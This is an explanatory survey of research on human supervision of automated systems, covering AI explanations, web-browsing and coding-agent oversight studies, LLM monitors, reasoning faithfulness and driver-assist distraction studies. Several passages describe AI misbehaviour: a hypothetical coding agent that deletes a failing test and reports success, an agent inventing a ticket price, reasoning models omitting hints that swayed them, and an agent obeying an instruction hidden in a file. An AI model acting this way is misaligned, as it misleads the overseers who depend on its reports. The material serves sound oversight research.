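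In the other experiment, participants could see possible hazards on both the suggested detour and the original route. The agent also gave longer reasons, which covered each hazard and how much weight it carried. Access to these reasons had little effect on complacency. Information that created ambiguity again appeared to encourage complacency, since people performed worse and decided faster. Differences between individuals also mattered more than they had when participants had less information.

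One interpretation is that reasons help most when they tell supervisors something they don't already know. People who could already see the hazards on both routes had less to learn from the agent. But Wright and colleagues changed both the amount of map information and the length of the reasons between the two experiments, so comparing the experiments cannot show which change mattered.

### Full and contrastive answers

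Unlike these experiments, a human study by Winikoff compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which address a particular foil. The study accompanied his method for generating contrastive explanations. Participants read three scenes about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none.

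Winikoff collected 161 responses and analysed 104. He removed 30 because the participants failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because their short and long answers about trust disagreed too much. The second filter removed about a fifth of the people who had passed the attention checks. It may have improved the data, but it also selected people by their answers to the question under study.

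Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both systems. With contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. For full explanations, one passage in the paper gives medians of 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, while another reverses them. The comparison holds either way, because both figures are below both contrastive medians.

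Explanations did not clearly increase trust. People who received no explanation gave median ratings of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, between the medians for full and contrastive explanations. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of either group that received explanations.

Winikoff also asked after each scene whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenes, people who had read a full explanation were less likely to say yes than people who had read none. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, the drone had agreed to guide a rescue worker but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The p-values were 0.010 and 0.012, where a p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Both are slightly above the stricter threshold of about 0.008 (0.05 divided by six)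 that would correct for testing six scenes. These results are a reason to doubt that full explanations help, but weak evidence that such explanations generally do harm.

Winikoff intended both systems to be trustworthy, and participants did not decide whether to rely on them. The study can therefore show whether explanations help people trust a system that deserves it, but not whether they reduce overtrust, because no scene contained a mistake for participants to catch.

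### Why the results differ

Length is the most obvious reason a full explanation might do worse than a short one. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations reduce trust and confidence. For example, the pancake robot's full explanation for taking ingredients from a cupboard gave five reasons, including that it wanted to make pancakes, while the contrastive answer said only that all the ingredients were at home.

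But participants' ratings do not strongly support this explanation. People who read full explanations did not rate them significantly lower in quality than people who read contrastive ones did, and both groups gave similar answers about whether the level of detail was right. In the convoy experiment, adding only the age of a report more than doubled the number of wrong acceptances, so a short, unhelpful addition can affect people more than a longer, clear one.

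*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) also suggests that the length and content of explanations have separate effects. It examines styles of explanation for remote vehicles that operators cannot watch directly. The researchers used an expert's spoken account of how such a vehicle behaves to generate explanations with different amounts of detail. In an online study with operators, the best style gave several possible reasons in few words. The researchers wanted to help operators form clear mental models, but an operator with a clear model may still rely on a vehicle at the wrong time, especially if the model is mistaken.

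Winikoff's full and contrastive explanations also differed in content, not just length. In two drone scenes, the drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation referred to the task of guiding the rescue worker. A careful reader might have taken this for a mistake. The contrastive answers left it out, so some of their advantage for the drone may have come from omitting a confusing reason.

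A contrastive answer can also fail because it addresses an alternative the person never had in mind. When Winikoff showed all participants both kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenes and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. They preferred the full explanation in the scene where a robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive answer was that the robot had a spatula, which explains why it did not toss the pancake. Winikoff suggests that many participants had not considered tossing. They may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, and the contrastive answer omitted that the first side was ready.

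The drone's flight to the charging station is an even clearer example. In the contrastive explanation, the drone flew there instead of charging because it was not yet at the station. Someone who expected it to guide the rescue worker would not learn why it had left. The full explanation at least included the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves, which his experiment did not do.

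A mismatched foil can explain why people sometimes preferred full explanations, but not why those explanations produced less trust. People may prefer an explanation because it is complete, even if it gives them more reasons for doubt. In the charging scene, for example, a full explanation draws attention to the drone having accepted a job without enough charge to do it, which participants who received no explanation may not have thought about.

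Reasons that reveal a system's weaknesses can therefore lower trust in it whether it is acting correctly or wrongly. Trust may have fallen in a system that was acting wrongly in the convoy experiment, where people who were given reasons trusted the agent least and caught most of its mistakes. A fall in trust shows that an explanation has failed only if the system deserved the trust it lost.

However, revealing a weakness can also raise trust. Dzindolet's students trusted an aid more when they knew why it might err, and people trusted the faulty scouting robot more when they heard how confident it was. The students had a general reason to forgive errors, and relied more on the aid even when they should not have. The robot's stated confidence, by contrast, varied from building to building, so people could follow the robot more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

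## Experiments on whether explanations help people find faults

The faulty scouting robot's explanations helped people catch its mistakes because its microphone sometimes contradicted its camera. Most faults are harder to spot. Suppose a coding agent reports that it corrected the rounding in the payment code and that all the tests now pass. Both statements are true, but the agent also deleted a test that kept failing. A developer can easily understand this report, but to find the fault she has to think of something it leaves out and go looking for it.

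False statements are also hard to catch when they fit the rest of an account, as the embankment drone's wrong battery reading does. An explanation might help the supervisor by showing her where to look, or it might make her feel that she has already checked the system.

### Debugging and reviews after a run

Ko and Myers (2004), in *Designing the Whyline*, built a debugging tool for Alice, a programming environment for beginners. When a program did something odd, or failed to do something, the programmer paused it and chose a "why did" or "why didn't" question from a menu. The tool worked backwards through the run and showed the cause. Ko and Myers tested it with people programming a simple version of Pac-Man. Those using the tool spent about an eighth as much time debugging as programmers who met identical bugs without it, and completed 40 per cent more tasks.

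Ko and Myers later made a version for Java programs. In a 2009 experiment, participants investigated two real bug reports from an open-source project. Those with the tool succeeded about three times as often as those with an ordinary debugger, and worked about twice as fast. Programmers using an ordinary debugger have to guess which code to inspect, and Ko and Myers observed that they rarely guess right.

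Everyone in these experiments knew that something had gone wrong, because they had a bug report or could see the game malfunctioning. The tool helped them find the cause. A supervisor reading a sensible account of an agent's work has to notice the failure first.

Structured reviews can help people notice faults. After an exercise, US Army units hold an after-action review, in which they compare what should have happened with what did and ask why. Researchers adapted this into a procedure for assessing AI agents, called AAR/AI. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna and colleagues had people who knew strategy games assess an agent that played one. Those who followed the procedure found more of the agent's faults than those who didn't, and located them more precisely. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

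One possible reason is that people who commit to an expectation can compare it with the agent's move. People without an expectation may find a reason for almost any move after seeing it. But these participants knew the game well and knew that their job was to find faults. A supervisor at work may have neither advantage, and she may have delegated the work to save the kind of time that a structured review takes.

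### Missed errors in a web-browsing agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) examines how people check an agent that browses the web for them. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live and take control of it. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew about such agents.

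In one study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Failed attempts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the basket | 1 of 9 | The agent reported adding three items, but the basket held two |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll to the appetiser section |
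| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price it could not find |

The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. The researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something different. For example, the aquarium's prices varied by day and were lower for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived outside the state. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

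The failure rates are imprecise because there were so few attempts. The 95 per cent interval for the aquarium task runs from about 52 to 98 per cent. The study still shows that people with full access to an agent's record can miss errors that change the answer. It had no group working without the agent, so it cannot show whether the agent made people more or less accurate.

Participants found that record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Some had doubts but did not pursue them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough, which may have been reasonable, since only the user can say how complete the list needs to be.

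### Three ways to summarize the record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tested three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text summary explained the answer and linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked those the agent had met, and listed its assumptions. Each participant used all three designs to judge finished work and could still consult the full record. For each design, two of the agent's answers were wrong and one was right.

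| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Linked text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

These counts come from the percentages in the paper. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "not enough information to decide" as an answer.

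People caught the most errors with the specification, but they also took the longest and went back to the full record more often than with the other designs. That extra reading may have helped them. However, each design came with its own set of tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the earlier study.

### Faster checking without better detection

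The researchers then combined the specification with the full record in a new interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption led to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer.

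The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (m_new − m_old) / s

Here m_new and m_old are the averages for the two interfaces, s is the standard deviation (the typical spread), and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67, and multiplying that by a J of 0.97 gives a g of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

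Overall accuracy barely changed. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73 per cent) with the old interface and 37 (77 per cent) with the new one, an effect size (g) of 0.18. The new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. The paper's averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which people had sometimes rejected when using the old interface.

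Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). A supervisor who is confident in a wrong answer is less likely to look again, so the added confidence could cancel out the benefit of faster checking.

The samples are too small to settle any of these effects. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface might do moderate harm or bring a large benefit. The interval for speed, −1.54 to 0.12, also includes zero. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it, and that comparison rests on only 11 missed errors per interface. Some of those errors may have come from the same person, and people may have missed different errors with each interface. The rise in confidence is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is not yet an established effect.

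The study may also have hidden a difference in accuracy, because participants could browse the web freely and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday use.

### How a reasonable process misled people

When participants in the study of summaries wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People in the earlier experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju also wrongly trusted plans that looked plausible.

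A sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. To compare aquarium tickets with annual passes, it makes sense to look up the prices, multiply the ticket prices by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent that makes up the child's price can describe exactly these steps, so a flowchart of them would not show that the price was made up.

People also tended to check what was easy to check. In the last study, they often redid the arithmetic or compared the agent's text with its screenshots, then missed an error elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic may make people trust the whole answer more, even though the answer is still wrong if the agent invented one of the prices.

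An account of the agent's steps also keeps people's attention on the sources it used. One participant complained that links to those sources pushed people to follow the agent's path. Another said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. To find a missing source, people would have to search for themselves, the work they had hoped to avoid.

Removing the process from the summary is not an easy solution, because participants said they felt lost without it. Seeing the process also helped some of them find errors. One participant knew that the task required the agent to check whether the writer of a review had a child, and noticed that the agent had skipped this step.

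Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks for unmet requirements might also have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, but they followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a tick, which only repeated the claim that the participant was supposed to check.

### Making checks cheaper

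These results fit a broader argument about why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

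This follows from the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose a system is wrong one time in five, a check would certainly find the error, and an undetected error wastes ten minutes. Checking saves two minutes on average, so if a check takes three minutes, people will do better to skip it. An explanation that shortens the check to 30 seconds makes it worthwhile. But an explanation that takes three minutes to follow doesn't change whether checking is worthwhile, and neither does one for a task that people could already check in 20 seconds.

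Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this argument in five online experiments with 731 participants. People had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right about as often. The AI either just named an exit or also highlighted a path to it on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

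The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had predicted no effect in the smallest mazes, where people can find the exit about as easily as they can check a path, but had expected one in the medium mazes. They suggest that the medium mazes were still not hard enough for the path to save much effort.

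Other experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use and how much a right answer paid. People accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its path in words, such as "left, up, right", than when it highlighted the path. The written path was no better than no explanation, even though it contained the same information as the highlighted one. In large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Participants in such experiments may therefore check less than they would at work if they have little to gain.

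In an extreme version, the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, this result would occur one time in twenty even if 18 per cent of people would accept at least one wrong answer. The design also has limited practical use, because a program that can detect where the path crosses a wall could reject the answer without asking anyone.

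The maze experiments are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, because the researchers varied that effort directly. But mazes are unusually favourable to explanations. Everybody knows that a path may not cross a wall, and every wrong answer came with a path that visibly did. The invented ticket price had no such obvious sign of error.

### Which answers an explanation can verify

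*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extends the argument beyond mazes. Fok and Weld claim that an explanation improves a person's decision on a particular case only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. Their standard of success is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

Fok and Weld compared 29 earlier results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI achieved complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, only three showed complementary performance, and in those three people also achieved it without explanations, when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. Classifying the explanations before running the experiments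 would be a stronger test.

Verifiable answers can help even when an AI is usually wrong. In their example, an AI that labels pictures is right only 10 per cent of the time, but people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone would accept its correct answers and label the remaining pictures herself. Her accuracy would then be

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

or 82 per cent. The gain is small because the AI seldom contributes anything, but its many mistakes do no harm.

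The same kind of explanation can verify some answers but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise from a film review doesn't establish that the review is favourable, because the writer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this kind of error "plausible but wrong". A person can also make the opposite error and reject a right answer because the AI gave a bad reason for it.

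Some claims are easy to prove but not to disprove. For example, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path leaves open whether there is one. A valid path to one exit also doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that an explanation would help people check which exit is nearest only if it showed the shortest path to every exit.

This distinction helps explain the errors in the web-browsing studies. A screenshot can confirm that a recipe contains tuna, but to confirm that the agent found *all* the tuna appetisers, the user needs something closer to the site's full list. The new interface made it easier to check what the agent had done, but it may have helped less with checking what the agent had left out. That could be why people worked faster without catching more errors, although a study of 12 people could also have missed a real improvement.

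### Stated reasons and actual causes

An explanation may help someone check an answer without being faithful to what produced it. Suppose an AI guesses the exit of a maze, and another program then draws a valid path to it. The path would verify the exit as well as one the AI had followed itself. A list of all the numbers inside a model might be completely faithful but useless for checking its answer. Fok and Weld therefore argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for an isolated decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do and find faults in the system itself.

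A supervisor usually has to judge more than one decision. Suppose a coding agent says it chose a software library because it is fast, when it actually followed an instruction hidden in a file it had read. The developer can test the library's speed whatever the agent's reason was. But she needs to know the real reason to learn that other people's files can influence what the agent does next.

Researchers have measured how often such influences appear in models' explanations. In a typical test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports using this method on reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate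 steps before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, the models mentioned it less than half the time.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 generally show that reasoning models often leave out what influenced their answers, though the rate depends on the model and the kind of influence. These tests cover only influences researchers planted. They do not show that written reasoning is worthless, because a model might fail to mention a simple hint but still write out the steps it needs for a complicated task. Supervisors also cannot assume that newer models will give fuller accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning it was harder to tell from the reasoning what the model was doing.

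Explanations computed from a BDI agent's trace avoid this problem because they don't rely on an account written by the agent, which could omit a real influence. They can still repeat a wrong sensor reading or be poorly translated into English.

The pizza task shows why supervisors of language-model agents should prefer records made by ordinary software to the model's description of its work. The participant believed the agent when it reported adding three items, although the browser's basket was better evidence of what the agent had ordered.

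### Monitors that point to unreported choices

A supervisor who doesn't know what is missing from an account might use a second program to look for it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tests language models as monitors of coding agents. The monitor looks for important choices that the user may want to check and points to the evidence for them. The user can inspect the cited code or messages without trusting the monitor's reasoning.

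Their benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples. In one, the researchers deleted several requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor had to find behaviour that the remaining text did not specify. In another, they changed a program in five ways that contradicted its documentation but still let it pass its existing tests. For instance, a program that should count only exact matches might be changed to accept answers with a similar meaning.

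The remaining part uses real conversations between developers and coding agents. In each, the developer objected to something the agent had chosen to do. The monitor received only the conversation before the objection and had to identify the choice. This test is realistic, but it includes only choices that a user noticed, and developers may most need help with faults that nobody objected to.

The researchers tested eight language models. Given the raw record of a conversation, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases. The researchers also wrote a program that groups each user request with the agent's actions and replies, and links everything to its source. All eight models did better with the record arranged this way, citing at least one correct piece of evidence in 37 to 61 per cent of cases.

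The researchers examined the failures of three models in detail and found that the monitor had usually received all the relevant evidence. This was true of every failure in the real conversations and of roughly 70 to 80 per cent in the other two parts. So models, like the people who checked the web-browsing agent, often need more than the right record to recognise an important choice.

Sun and colleagues also built their method into a coding agent's review process and tried it on five research tasks, each based on a publicly documented problem. In one task, the agent was choosing between versions of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. A version trained on extra examples scored 90 out of 120, against 86 for the original, and the agent recommended it when working without the review. With the review, the agent found that eight of the extra examples were altered copies of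 test items, so it reported this and kept the original. In the other four tasks, the agent also disclosed the main problem only when it had the review. These results are demonstrations, since the researchers chose the tasks and ran each one once with the review and once without.

Every conversation in the main benchmark contained a choice worth reporting. A useful monitor must also avoid false alerts, so the researchers tested three models on 50 conversations that warranted an alert and 50 that did not.

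| Monitor | How it received the record | Alerts when warranted | Alerts when not warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| | Arranged | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| | Arranged | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| | Arranged | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert almost every time, so a developer could learn very little from its alerts. GLM-5.3 with the arranged record was the most selective, but it missed nearly half of the choices it should have reported.

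False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday work if fewer conversations contained a choice worth checking. Suppose one in ten did. In 1,000 conversations, GLM-5.3 would correctly raise an alert in 54 of the 100 with such a choice, and wrongly in 144 of the other 900. Only 27 per cent of its 198 alerts would be justified. A developer might dismiss a false alert quickly because each one comes with its evidence. But if nearly three in four are false, she may start to ignore alerts, including those that point to a real fault.

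## Usage records and surveys of systems in service

In most experiments, people supervise a system for an hour or two on tasks they did not choose. Car owners and users of coding agents supervise one system for weeks or months and decide when to switch it on.

### Distraction in cars that steer themselves

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering within the lane. To study how people use it, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed volunteers who drove instrumented cars for four weeks.

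*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 people who drove Volvo S90s with a system called Pilot Assist. Analysts marked every second of film in which a driver was eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something similar. They included only driving above 25 miles per hour on motorways and similar roads, about 8,620 miles in total. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of driving time that each group spent on distracting activities.

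| Group | Weeks 1–2, no automation | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, no automation | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B: after one update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C: after both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B at first did fewer distracting things with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they did more. This looks like the complacency that appeared in the cockpit experiments, though it took weeks to develop. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on distracting activities from the start.

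IIHS's own summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole four weeks, this was true only of group C. Weighted by hours driven, group A's figures were about 11 per cent with Pilot Assist and 14 per cent without, and group B's were about 11 and 12 per cent.

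The late rise in group B is also based on very little driving. Its ten members used Pilot Assist for a total of about 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so 24.7 per cent is only about nine minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent on things like eating and grooming, and a few snacks could account for it. Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, which makes its figures much more reliable, although they come from only nine people.

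Group C differed from the other groups in its recruitment and training as well as its software. For this group, the researchers recruited people who drove at least 100 miles a week on motorways. They told group C mainly about the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard about its limitations. Any of these differences could have affected how closely the drivers watched the road.

The study also cannot show that Pilot Assist caused the distraction, because drivers chose when to use it. A driver who wants to eat a sandwich may switch it on for that reason. If she would have eaten while driving anyway, the automation might have made that safer, but if she ate only because the car was steering, it probably made the drive more dangerous.

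Steering assistance may do more than speed control to encourage drivers to take their hands off the wheel. In an earlier IIHS study from the same programme, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people using adaptive cruise control alone were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than people driving without it. With Pilot Assist, which also assists with steering, group A's hands-free time rose from 0.5 per cent in the first fortnight to 6.2 per cent in the second.

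### Learning the timing of attention reminders

Carmakers try to limit distraction with reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation adapted to the reminders in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's system, Autopilot, switched on.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, a message and a flashing blue light appeared on the central display. After up to about 15 seconds without a response, a tone sounded. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout. Until then, a nudge of the wheel was enough to stop the sequence.

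The drivers received 3,858 reminders, and 98 per cent ended at the silent first stage. The rates changed from week to week.

| Week | Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

First-stage reminders became 26 per cent more frequent and escalations became 64 per cent less frequent. The size of the fall in escalations is uncertain (95 per cent interval 23 to 83 per cent) because only 72 reminders escalated in all.

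Drivers seem to have learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent looking at neither the road nor the display was 9 points higher. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder stopped.

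The drivers had formed an accurate mental model of the reminders, but not of the car's ability to drive. Knowing that she has 15 seconds before the tone does not help a driver predict whether the car will detect a lorry stopped in her lane.

The reminders were also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage reminders that the analysts could judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver could also stop the message with a knee while reading her phone. Because the message appeared on the central display, it drew drivers' eyes from the road. They looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56 per cent of the time during it.

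Sixteen reminders ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of them. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, so the prospect of losing Autopilot may have deterred that driver, but most of this evidence comes from one person. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, perhaps because they had not understood the message.

The researchers analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after them, so they could not say how attentive people were on the rest of the trip. InsideEVs reported an older study that compared drivers' glances before and after they switched Autopilot off, on 290 occasions. Drivers looked away from the road more while it was on. But people who have just taken over usually have a reason to watch the road, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

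It is also unclear whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. IIHS cites research showing that longer lapses make a crash more likely, but adds that lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good.

### What owners believe their cars can do

For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2023), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 American owners in 2021 who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise in a Cadillac, ProPILOT Assist in a Nissan or Infiniti, or Tesla's Autopilot. They asked what the owners expected the car to do, because film shows only where drivers look.

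Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable not watching the road while the car drove, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users. None of the three systems could replace the driver, and all could require the driver to intervene suddenly. The researchers also asked users which activities were safe with the system on and with it off.

| Activity that owners called safe | Super Cruise, on (off) | ProPILOT Assist, on (off) | Autopilot, on (off) |
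|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 52% (1%) | 8% (3%) | 29% (2%) |
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 76% (9%) | 27% (5%) | 36% (4%) |
| Texting | 60% (2%) | 14% (2%) | 32% (3%) |

Some of these beliefs agree with the manufacturers' rules. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving under certain conditions, so its users had good reason to think this could be safe. Tesla and Nissan required hands on the wheel at all times, so the 29 per cent of Autopilot users who thought otherwise had an unjustified expectation.

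No manufacturer's rules allowed drivers to look away from the road. Super Cruise has a camera that monitors the driver's gaze because the driver must keep watching. Many of its users seem to have concluded that they could take their eyes off the road because they could take their hands off the wheel. Volvo's S90 manual repeatedly states that drivers remain responsible for speed, distance and steering, yet some of the filmed drivers spent a third of their Pilot Assist time on other things. People may know such a rule and still think it overcautious.

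Almost half of Autopilot users said the car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, compared with about a quarter of the other two groups. Yet Autopilot users were much more willing than ProPILOT Assist users to let the car drive unwatched. Surprises apparently do not always lower trust, although the published percentages do not show whether the users who had to intervene were the same ones who were willing to let the car drive unwatched.

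Drivers also misread what the system was doing. The researchers asked whether it had ever shut off and refused to restart, by which they meant a lockout for inattention. Twenty people described something else, such as bad weather or a normal deactivation when they steered. Drivers will not learn from a lockout if they mistake it for a technical fault. They may also never discover where the system stops working if they mistake its technical limits for penalties.

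Owners reported that reminders had mixed effects. Among those who had received one while doing something else, 36 per cent of Autopilot users said they now did such things less often, but 19 per cent said more often. Among Super Cruise users, 7 per cent said less often and 10 per cent said more often.

The differences between brands may come from the buyers as well as the cars. A quarter of the Tesla owners were under 35, compared with 4 per cent of the Cadillac owners. A few people also seem to have answered carelessly or as a joke, since six per cent of Tesla owners said they at least sometimes slept while driving with Autopilot off. All the answers describe cars from 2021 or earlier, whose software and monitoring have since changed.

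### Approvals and interruptions of a coding agent

Coding agents leave a much fuller record than cars because every request and action passes through the developer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses these records to describe how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for all actions, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

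People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

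Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt to correct it, so an increase in interruptions suggests that they are still watching. The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed. A heading in its article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

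The figures fit both readings, because the interruption rate depends on how often the agent goes wrong as well as on how closely people watch. Let f be the share of turns that go wrong and q the chance that the user notices and interrupts. If users interrupt only for faults, the interruption rate is

f × q

Suppose 10 per cent of a beginner's turns go wrong and she catches half of the faults, so she interrupts 5 per cent of turns. Later she gives the agent harder work, 30 per cent of turns go wrong, and she catches three in ten of the faults. She now interrupts 9 per cent of turns, but the share of turns with faults she misses has risen from 5 to 21 per cent. If the share of faulty turns had stayed at 10 per cent, the same rise in interruptions would mean that she had become much better at catching faults. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need to know how many faults users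 missed, for example by tracing bugs back to the sessions that introduced them.

Approvals are also a poor measure of checking. A developer may click "approve" thirty times without reading anything, or approve everything automatically and then read each changed line before using the code. An experienced user who now checks the finished work instead of the individual steps will look as careless in the approval log as one who has stopped checking altogether.

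Experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it well before then. Part of the increase in automatic approval may therefore reflect which users stayed rather than changes in their habits.

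Anthropic's staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, falling from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. These interventions were counted per session and over calendar time, so the decline does not contradict the rise in interruptions per turn among outside users.

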